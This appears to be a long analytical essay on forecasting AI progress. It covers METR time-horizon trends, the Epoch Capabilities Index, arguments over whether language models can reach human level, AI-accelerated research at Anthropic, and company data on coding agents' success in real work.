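Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of system $j$, and all the systems share the same $f$. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was only slightly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. A system therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's plot shows both as the same tenfold rise.

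A flexible curve such as a spline can fit chance patterns, so Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. By their best estimates, the spline was more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction affects GPT-4-era models far more than those of 2026.

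Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their ability estimates $\alpha_j$ and plotted those instead of horizons, the result was almost identical to METR's original plot. METR may have been tracking a steady rise in ability even where it converted that ability into minutes inaccurately. The more serious problem for forecasts is that longer tasks may not follow the straight line that fits most of the current range. If the line flattens or steepens beyond 30 hours, the amount of improvement needed for each further doubling would change.

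The 80% horizons deserve less trust than the 50% ones. METR (2026) explains that its curve has too few parameters to fit both ends of the data separately. If a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the whole curve may flatten, which lowers the model's 80% horizon even if it is no worse at short tasks. METR agrees that a spline would be better, but it had treated the 80% figure as something of an afterthought and wanted a method that was easy to understand. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concludes that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

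The same analysis fitted four reasonable growth curves to the January data. They matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR had earlier compared growth curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, and added that tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but it also means the data can't rule out a ceiling.

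### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second trend

The ECI draws on a wider range of benchmarks. Its formula resembles METR's, with a model's capability in place of $\log h$ and a benchmark's difficulty in place of $\log t$. A steady yearly gain in ECI points therefore corresponds to a constant doubling time for $h$.

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year in the two years to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, above the earlier trend. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in early 2024, around the time METR's trend steepened. The similar timing makes it less likely that the faster growth in horizons comes only from METR's choice of coding tasks.

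Progress on the ECI may have sped up again, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information from the company. Its main estimate, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

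### From a working week to a working year

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, the number of doublings needed to reach it is

$$n = \log_2\frac{2000}{40} \approx 5.6 .$$

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach a one-year (2,000-hour) horizon about 20 months after the November update, in the middle of 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take about 39 months, until early 2030. The calculation assumes that one of these rates holds throughout, that the starting figure is right, and that the idea of a 2,000-hour task makes sense.

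Changing the other inputs shows which uncertainties matter most. The reliability rows use the logistic curve with $\beta = 1$, an illustrative value.

| Change to the calculation | Extra doublings | Extra months at 3.6 per doubling | Extra months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| True starting horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 1.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 99% success instead of 50% | 6.6 | 24 | 46 |
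| A field where horizons are 100 times shorter | 6.6 | 24 | 46 |

Even a large error in the human times delays the date by only a few months, since exponential growth soon makes up for a lower start. The pace of growth matters much more, as the gap between 20 and 39 months shows. *METR Time Horizons* expected the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025 to slow in 2026 or 2027 as AI companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. The next section examines this argument, along with reasons growth might speed up.

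The ECI gives a rough second estimate. From GPT-5, which Epoch AI fixed at 150, to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose 19 points while the horizon doubled about 3.5 times, or 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a model with a one-year horizon would score about 31 points above Astra. Reaching that score would take about 26 months if the index rose 14 points a year, and about 13 months at twice that pace. Two models are a weak basis for the points-per-doubling figure, and this estimate, like the first, assumes that recent trends will continue.

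It may be impossible to confirm that AI has reached a one-year horizon, because timing several people on even one such task would take years of their work. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* suggests that METR may never be able to tell whether a system's horizon exceeds about 200 hours, a level the current trend would reach in a little over eight months. Researchers are working on substitutes, such as having AI judges estimate task difficulty or observing how people use AI in practice. But many of these measures wouldn't be in human hours, so they couldn't simply extend METR's trend line.

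It is also unclear how many year-long tasks there are. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, whereas teams routinely split up a month's work. A large software project may consist mostly of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of almost any size, with some assigning the work and others doing it. In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, the curve relating human time to difficulty would be nearly flat beyond 80 hours, and a small gain in ability could extend the horizon from weeks to years.

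Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed that understanding might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take, since extra people can speed up only the parts of a project that can be done at the same time.

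### Why a one-year horizon would not by itself be AGI

A system with a one-year horizon would fail at about half of year-long tasks. If its curve had $\beta = 1$, it would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 500 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 20 hours. Frequent failure matters much more when the first sign of it is a collapsed bridge or a lost lawsuit than when a program can check the result, as in METR's tasks, and the owner can discard bad work and try something else. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects them to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, but they could still reach any given length years later.

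The horizon would also apply only to software tasks. METR has found that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The table's last row shows what a hundredfold gap would mean for a field that improved at the same pace. For some kinds of work, a horizon may be of little use for predicting which tasks AI can do. On video understanding tasks, METR found little correlation between how long people took and whether AI succeeded, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result by Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

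METR warns against taking an eight-hour horizon to mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job. Its tasks resemble work given to a new freelancer, with clear instructions and a definite end. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score, and METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Results from the judgement tasks in the November update support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses AI companies' internal data to argue that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

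A year-long horizon would still be strong evidence of some abilities that AI has lacked. A person who starts a year-long project as a newcomer knows a great deal about it by the end. An AI system that completed such projects would need to build up and use that knowledge too, through either real long-term memory or very good notes. Its success would be directly relevant to long-term memory storage, for which GPT-5 scored zero, but would not show whether the system could do other kinds of work, as most definitions of AGI require.

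*METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: the rapid growth is temporary, AGI will arrive in the late 2020s, or AI could saturate METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without being AGI. Many forecasts based on time horizons leave out the last possibility. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* allows for it by treating AGI as a later step than month-long coding tasks. Assuming time horizons double every 3.5 months, it calculates that AI will be able to do those tasks in 23.8 months, then adds two years to reach AGI, which gives a date in 2029. METR's data support the 23.8 months, but the added two years, about half the total, rest only on an interpretation of the phrase "a few years".

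## Whether present methods can carry progress to human level

Extending a trend in time horizons or ECI scores assumes that the methods behind past progress can keep producing it. Nearly all of today's leading systems are large language models trained with a combination of pre-training and reinforcement learning. If this approach can reach human level, forecasters mainly need to estimate how long it will take. Otherwise, scores may rise for years and still level off before systems reach human level.

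### The first-step objection

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation, thought that optimism about AI rested on a "first-step fallacy", which is to treat an early success as a step toward a goal when the method may be unable to go any further. By 1954 programmers had built mechanical dictionaries that converted a text into another language piece by piece, and many researchers felt that a working translation system was close. Bar-Hillel, quoted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), argued that they were wrong because the many problems they had solved quickly were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were "very hard indeed". Five government agencies spent about $16 million on the research over the next ten years without getting high-quality translation.

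Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, found the same pattern of early success and unexpected difficulty across the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. After writing a chess program, Simon and two colleagues added that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence". In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat that program in 35 moves. The same year Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen.

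*Mind Over Machine*, a 1986 book by Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, compares the hope that existing methods will lead to human-level AI to the belief that someone climbing a tree is making progress toward reaching the moon. The climber does get closer with every branch, and measurements would show a steady trend. But the tree's height limits the climb, and nobody can work out that height from the distance climbed so far.

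The best-known recent version of this objection is Melanie Mitchell's 2021 essay "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think". Journalists and companies had described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps toward general AI. Mitchell argued that these descriptions assume narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, and that people keep overlooking the difficulty of giving machines common sense.

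The best-known AI successes since Dreyfus wrote have led to very different things. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of chess positions, and the same approach later produced stronger chess programs but little else. Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM spent years trying to turn it into an adviser for cancer doctors, with little success, and sold much of its health-data business in 2022. AlphaGo could only play Go, but its successor AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by much the same method. Reinforcement learning, part of that method, is now a main stage in training language models. AlphaGo itself was a dead end, but an observer in 2016 would have struggled to tell from the Go results alone that part of its method would prove useful well beyond Go.

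Unlike all three, language models already do many kinds of work, so a critic can't dismiss them as narrow systems like Deep Blue. A critic making the first-step objection has to argue that they will stop before reaching human level at some of that work, or that they lack something that human-level work requires.

### The box in the pen

In 1960 Bar-Hillel also argued that no existing or imaginable program could ever choose the right meaning of "pen" when translating "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. The grammar allows either meaning, but a human reader knows that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, so the pen must be a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he considered the idea of giving it one too fanciful to discuss.

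Current language models correctly translate Bar-Hillel's example sentence, "The box was in the pen." He was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world and that the programs of 1960 had no way to get it. The mistake was to assume that people would have to write that knowledge down for the machine. A network trained to predict text learns a great deal about boxes, pens and toddlers, because that knowledge improves its predictions.

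Dreyfus's record is similarly mixed. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* argued that people handle information in ways that programmers can't write down as explicit rules, such as tolerating ambiguity and separating the essential from the accidental. It concluded that progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only existing prototype. Modern neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain and learn from examples, support the first claim but not the second, since they run on digital computers. Dreyfus also correctly reported in 1965 that no chess program played even amateur chess, but a program called Mac Hack beat him two years later.

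A more recent set of predictions has fared worse. In *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson for students that includes a web search they ran in January 2025, Bergstrom and West apply the objection to language models. They give "LLMs can't do math yet, but they will only get better" as an example of hype. Less than two years later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bergstrom and West also expected serious problems soon, as developers ran out of human writing and began training models on text produced by other models. This can cause model collapse, in which models degrade from one generation to the next.

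Model collapse occurs when developers train on model output indiscriminately. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a proof checker or a set of tests filters out the bad output first, so a model can learn from its own successful attempts. This is harder to do for tasks that require judgement, where nobody has an easy-to-run filter of the same quality. The prediction about data may therefore hold for some skills even though it failed for mathematics.

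### Choosing examples after the event

Skeptics can cite Simon's failure as evidence that impressive early results can come from a method that soon stalls. Bar-Hillel's case supports those who expect progress to continue, since it shows that an expert can identify a real obstacle and still be wrong to think it permanent. We can't use either case to estimate how likely language models are to stall, because people chose both as examples after learning the outcomes.

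Suppose that eight broad AI methods had exciting early results and that two of them eventually reached their goals. A sceptic could truthfully cite just the six failures, and an optimist just the two successes. Only the full list shows that two in eight succeeded after an exciting start. Nobody has compiled such a list for AI with agreed rules for what counts as a method or a goal. Even if someone did, few entries would resemble a method that has kept improving for years across many subjects.

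Choosing which forecasters to quote creates a similar bias. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", accepted the Dreyfuses' history as "approximately correct as far as it goes". But McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, added that it left out the research programme on common sense that he had proposed in 1958. Because that programme looked hard from the start, McCarthy had always expected AI to be a difficult scientific problem. A history built around Simon's boldest remarks makes the field look more naive than it was. Lists of supposed limits that AI has overcome have the opposite flaw. They rarely include critics who correctly said that a method would fail, because developers abandoned the method and people forgot the argument.

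### The case for extending the trend

The argument for extrapolation is stronger now than it was for Simon, who had a few programs and a few years of results. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Over many orders of magnitude, the returns to that growth have followed a regular pattern, which researchers call a scaling law. If $C$ is training compute and $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, the simplest version is

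$$L(C) = a\,C^{-\alpha} .$$

Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that $\alpha$ was about 0.05. At that value, multiplying compute by ten cuts the loss by 11%, whether the starting model is small or huge. If compute grows fivefold a year, the loss falls by about 8% a year. This regularity lets a company use small models to predict a large model's loss before paying to train it, which Simon could not have done for a chess program.

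Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, and Sarma and colleagues caution that its relationship to general intelligence is unclear. But as loss has fallen, scores have risen on tests designed without scaling laws in mind. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts reach. Researchers then made Humanity's Last Exam, which they intended to be much harder. An early score was 8%, and the best by early 2026 was 37%.

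The breadth of the progress is also some evidence that present methods can go further. Developers had to rebuild or replace chess search methods for almost any other task, but they use much the same networks and training for translation, programming, images and mathematics. Each new field where this approach works makes it a little less likely that the earlier successes depended on some peculiarity of text. The evidence remains weaker where success is hard to check, as with the judgement tasks discussed earlier.

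Investment is a reason to expect the inputs to keep growing for a while. Sarma and colleagues compare the more than $300 billion a year that large technology companies were spending on AI infrastructure with the roughly $500 million that Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, received over a decade. They warn against treating this money as an independent forecast, because the companies that invest most often make the boldest claims, and some may be spending mainly for fear that a competitor will get there first.

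Defenders of the trend also ask sceptics to say what will stop it. That is a reasonable request of someone who predicts a stop by a certain date, but less reasonable of everyone who doubts the forecast, because the first-step objection is that there may be an obstacle nobody has noticed. Bar-Hillel's colleagues couldn't have listed the problems they would fail to solve either. But a sceptic who names no obstacle can always say that it lies further ahead, so no result short of human-level AI would count against them.

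### Curves that flatten and inputs that run out

No exponential trend lasts for ever. Many follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens toward a ceiling $K$:

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}} .$$

When $y$ has reached a fraction $f = y/K$ of the ceiling, it is lower than the early exponential by exactly the fraction $f$, and its growth rate has fallen from $r$ to $r(1-f)$. The two curves are practically identical at 1% of the ceiling, but by 25% the growth rate has fallen by a quarter.

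A slowdown of that size would be hard to see in METR's data because the estimate of the recent doubling time is so uncertain. If horizons do follow an S-curve, the 40-hour figure for GPT-6 Astra could therefore be a quarter of the ceiling, which would be 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. It could equally be a thousandth of the ceiling. Knowing that all curves flatten doesn't help a forecaster choose between these possibilities.

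A forecaster with no idea where the ceiling is might use a rule that the astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed in 1993. If the present is a random moment in the lifetime of a trend that has already lasted $T$ years, then

$$P(\text{at least } x \text{ more years}) = \frac{T}{T + x} .$$

METR traces the growth in time horizons back seven years to 2019, so the rule gives a 78% chance that it will continue for at least two more years and a 50% chance that it will continue for at least seven. Few people know as little about AI as the rule assumes, so these figures are only a starting point. But they show that not knowing where the limit lies is no reason to expect the trend to stop immediately.

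There is no general reason for a ceiling on AI ability to coincide with human ability. Chess and Go programs kept improving after they surpassed the best human players. The case for a human ceiling is stronger for systems that only imitate human text, because the best prediction of what an average writer will say next is something an average writer would say. Reinforcement learning weakens that case where it can reward better answers than people usually give.

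The limits on inputs are easier to estimate. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year. To keep compute growing fivefold a year, a developer would have to multiply its spending by $5/1.4 \approx 3.6$ annually. After five years the run would cost almost $600 billion, nearly twice the yearly infrastructure spending of all the large technology companies in the comparison with Cyc. These figures are illustrative, but starting with a budget ten times smaller would delay the problem by less than two years. Unless hardware gets cheaper much faster, the growth in compute has to slow within roughly a decade.

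Slower growth in computing power needn't stop progress, because developers also find ways to get more from the same amount of it. But a forecaster who extends a curve from the 2010s and 2020s through the 2030s is assuming that better algorithms will make up for the slowdown in an input that had been growing several-fold a year.

### What language models may be missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, argues that models which generate text one token at a time can't reach human-level intelligence. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his argument, these models lack a world model (an internal model that predicts how a situation will develop), any grounding in the senses, and the capacity to plan. He proposes a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which learns by predicting abstract features of what it observes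 instead of the next word. He has said that human-level AI will take "several years if not a decade" and could take much longer, so his disagreement with optimists is more about the method than the date.

LeCun has also offered a mathematical argument. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of $n$ tokens stays on course with probability

$$(1 - e)^n .$$

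With $e = 0.001$ and $n = 10{,}000$, that is less than one chance in 20,000. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that errors can't be corrected, which looks wrong for current models. A model that reasons at length can notice a mistake and go back, and one that writes software can run the tests and try again. Some systems complete tasks lasting a working week, which they couldn't do without recovering from mistakes. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that language models can plan in an unfamiliar environment, at least when the goal is definite. There is less evidence about grounding in the senses, because most benchmarks central to the debate consist of text or simple images.

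Continual learning is a harder gap to close. People get better at a job by doing it, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so a result from one session is available in the next only if it is in the notes or the prompt. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a system trained to imitate people can't acquire this ability to keep learning, because imitation captures the products of human learning but not the process that updates a person's mind. Optimists reply that reinforcement learning already goes beyond imitation, and that companies have had little reason to solve the problem while they can release an improved model every few months. Both replies may be true and still leave the gap open, because a new general model wouldn't contain what a particular client decided last week.

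The speed of learning matters too. A child hears about 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. Needing so much data is harmless where data is plentiful, but it would be a serious handicap in work that depends on a handful of examples, such as learning how one office does things. If a new colleague needs five demonstrations of a task, an assistant that learned 100 times more slowly would need 500, and most employers would give up well before then. Current models often do learn from a few examples in the prompt, but they don't retain what they learned once the prompt is gone.

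A related doubt concerns originality. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the word *hyperpolation* for extending a pattern into a dimension that the examples don't cover, as opposed to filling in gaps or continuing a line. Some critics think language models are systematically bad at this, and that this is why their jokes and stories disappoint. People find it hard too, so poor performance by AI doesn't by itself show that the method has a limit. Researchers would need to measure performance on such tasks over time to tell whether the weakness is permanent or temporary.

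### Whether a new paradigm rescues the sceptic

Sarma and colleagues call people "paradigm shift advocates" if they think that deep learning is a sound foundation but that scaling it up won't be enough. This group ranges from researchers who expect a few targeted improvements to those who expect a radical departure. Participants in a 2026 online debate discussed whether the need for a new paradigm is a good reason to expect human-level AI to be far off.

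Some people thought the extrapolation could hold even if present methods fell short. They pointed out that the trend already includes changes of method, from chatbots to models that could search the web, then to models that reason at length, and then to agents that carry out long tasks. Anyone who extrapolates the trend is already assuming more changes of this kind. The same people also expected companies to look much harder for alternatives if scaling stopped producing gains. At present, a company that gets reliable gains from a larger training run has little reason to put its best people on speculative work. Without those gains, every leading company would have the same incentive to search, and they would have far more researchers and computers than earlier generations had.

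The sceptic can answer that all these changes kept the same core, a network that is trained on text and whose parameters don't change in use. A run of modest changes is weak evidence about when a large one will arrive. Funding helps but can't guarantee a discovery. Generous funding in the 1980s, for example, didn't turn expert systems into general intelligence.

The need for a new paradigm is a better reason for being uncertain about when human-level AI will arrive than for expecting it to arrive late. If nobody can predict when the discovery will come, sceptics who expect it to take thirty years and optimists who expect it within two both need some further reason. For sceptics, this could be a list of approaches to continual learning that researchers have tried at scale without success.

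### The intractability argument

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a far more sweeping claim: that no machine learning method, present or future, could in practice produce human-like intelligence. They imagined an engineer with ideal conditions, including any learning method and as many examples of human behaviour as the engineer can collect. The engineer has to find a program $A$ of limited size that behaves as a human might slightly more often than a random guess would:

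$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon .$$

Here $s$ is a situation drawn from a distribution $D$, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ contains those that a human might show in $s$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that anyone who could do this efficiently could also efficiently solve another learning problem already proved to be NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems. If they are right, the engineer's task is intractable, meaning that the time and data it requires become unattainable as the situations grow more complex.

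The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about $D$. The NP-hard problem requires a method that works for every possible distribution of situations and behaviours, including ones designed to be difficult. Human-like AI has to handle only the human distribution, which may have a lot of helpful structure. Similarly, nobody knows an efficient method for factoring every large number on an ordinary computer, though powers of ten are easy to factor.

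Guerzhoy identified two barriers to repairing the proof. Its defenders would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour has the structure that makes it hard to learn. They would also have to account for how any particular learning system learns some patterns more easily than others, since the patterns in human behaviour might be among the easier ones.

Guerzhoy's reply seems right, and it means the theorem adds little to forecasts. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance, so at least one large part of human behaviour is learnable at a practical size. Intractability concerns how the computation required grows, so a defender could still expect it to become prohibitive in complicated enough situations, but the theorem doesn't give the level of complexity at which that would happen. Guerzhoy's reply shows only that this proof hasn't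 ruled out learning human-like intelligence, not that learning it is feasible.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Most of these objections concern whether the trend will slow. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is evidence that it has sped up at one company. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, using the pace before October 2025 as the baseline.

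| Measure | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of the change in pace | About 2 times | Roughly 1.3 to 3 times |
| Growth in Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% interval) |
| The same growth under other choices of analysis | | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when the analysis includes all developers' models | 1.4 times | |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | "Substantially uncertain" |

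The increase is clearest in models the public hasn't seen. Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the company's estimate from 1.7 times to 1.9. It also rules out a reading that Mowshowitz notes someone could argue for from released models alone, that the pace stayed the same apart from a single jump with Mythos. There are at least two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

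METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025, but that AI, mostly working with researchers, now accounts for most of the difference. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life".

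Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking the most important steps in this reasoning. They cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, as well as details of possible bottlenecks. METR reports that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and said it aimed to withhold confidential details that could accelerate other developers. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret some of the redacted evidence.

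METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It is therefore reasonable to take the estimates as the honest judgement of people who saw much more than the public has. The published benchmark figures alone support a weaker conclusion, that progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, though by an uncertain amount. Those figures also come from well-specified tasks, as Lorica (2026) emphasizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so the acceleration may not extend to messier work.

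### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capability grows through additional training compute and through better algorithms, and AI has sped up only the algorithms. Let $c$ and $a$ be the original contributions of compute and algorithms to the growth rate. To make total growth $s$ times as fast while $c$ stays the same, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

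$$\frac{s(c + a) - c}{a} = s + (s - 1)\frac{c}{a} .$$

If compute and algorithms originally contributed equally, doubling total growth through algorithms alone means tripling algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. For simplicity, Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it would take nine times as much research labour.

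Cotra then allows for diminishing returns: faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace requires more and more help from AI. The present figure may be around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from their internal models, but this agreement provides limited support because the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. Before any allowance for diminishing returns, the same formulas with equal contributions imply 2.6 to 25 times as much labour for METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, and about 3.2 times as much for the 1.4 for all developers.

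### The links in the feedback loop

Better AI can speed up research that produces better AI, and some forecasters expect this loop to carry progress past human level very quickly. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's report strongly supports the conclusion that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only moderately supports the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating even without more computing power.

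The second conclusion depends on three links. More capable AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to increase the total research effort, and the extra effort has to yield more capable AI. In a simplified version, let $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ be the strengths of these links, so that a gain of one unit in capability leads to a further gain of $k = k_1 k_2 k_3$. The gains add up to

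$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - k} \qquad \text{if } k < 1,$$

and grow without limit if $k$ is 1 or more. With $k = 0.5$ the loop doubles the original gain, and with $k = 0.9$ it multiplies it by ten. One weak link can hold $k$ below 1 however strong the others are.

Davidson finds the link from capability to labour best supported, since a moderate rise in the ECI seems to have produced a large rise in useful research work. The evidence for the link from labour to total effort is less decisive. A doubling of pace without faster growth in compute counts against some economists' argument that a shortage of computing power for experiments would make extra labour nearly useless, but the shortage could still begin to matter later. Some algorithms may also show their benefits only in larger training runs, so researchers with fixed compute might never discover them. METR saw no obvious bottleneck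 over the next year, which is some evidence against both possibilities, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

Davidson raises the estimate for the link from effort to capability only slightly. Part of the recent speed-up happened because progress was easier than expected, for instance through reinforcement learning, and someone who doubts that AI was the main cause should give this explanation more weight. Davidson thinks the question of an accelerating loop "could go either way", but expects fully automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster even without one.

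If the first-step objection is right and language models have a ceiling, the loop will bring developers to it sooner by speeding up research. The loop could also shorten the search for a replacement, but only if AI can help find new approaches as well as refine existing ones. METR's figures come from well-specified tasks, whereas finding a new paradigm would depend heavily on choosing which unpromising-looking ideas deserve years of work. Anthropic's Fable 5 did barely better than guessing at choosing the better of two research proposals.

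## How AI performs in real work compared with tests

METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic came from well-specified tasks, as most benchmark results do. Premise 4 is that an ability measured in tests will also show in real work. Evidence for it has to come from tasks that people wanted done regardless of any test. Such evidence was scarce until 2026, when AI companies began to publish how often agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them.

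### Delegated research at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026), a report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, estimates how often the agents finish a delegated task without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

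These numbers don't come from an experiment. In OpenAI's first report, published in September and also called *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the human time for each task was an estimate. The September figures left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may often have been the ones with no clear check. The words "without human help" also matter, since over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the six months before that report had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so rates from the two reports may not match.

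Success depended heavily on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model for its users. A laboratory that delegated more monitoring would report a higher average success rate with the same agents.

OpenAI's researchers rely on these agents even though the agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

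A simple calculation shows how an agent that usually fails can still save time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person redoes the whole task if the attempt is bad. With a success rate $p$, the expected human time is

$$0.5 + 3(1-p) \text{ hours}.$$

This comes to 2.8 hours at March's 23%, which is hardly worth the trouble, and 2.1 hours at October's 46%, a saving of almost a third. The calculation assumes that checking catches every failure. If checking misses bad work, delegation can take more time than it saves.

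The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra. In the September report, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

Google's evidence on Gemini 4 Argon, a model it released in October, is also mixed. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that software engineers who used it submitted over 35% more code through agents and had to withdraw nearly a third fewer changes. The Chrome team finished months of restructuring in weeks. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, only the automation of some components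 with people still involved. These findings are compatible, since a project in which coding takes 30% of the time would still take 85% as long if AI doubled coding speed. Before the release, Corpas's *Gemini 4 Argon devuelve a Google a la pelea por la IA* (2026) reported that some Google employees doubted the model's real performance despite its first-rate test results.

### Freelance projects

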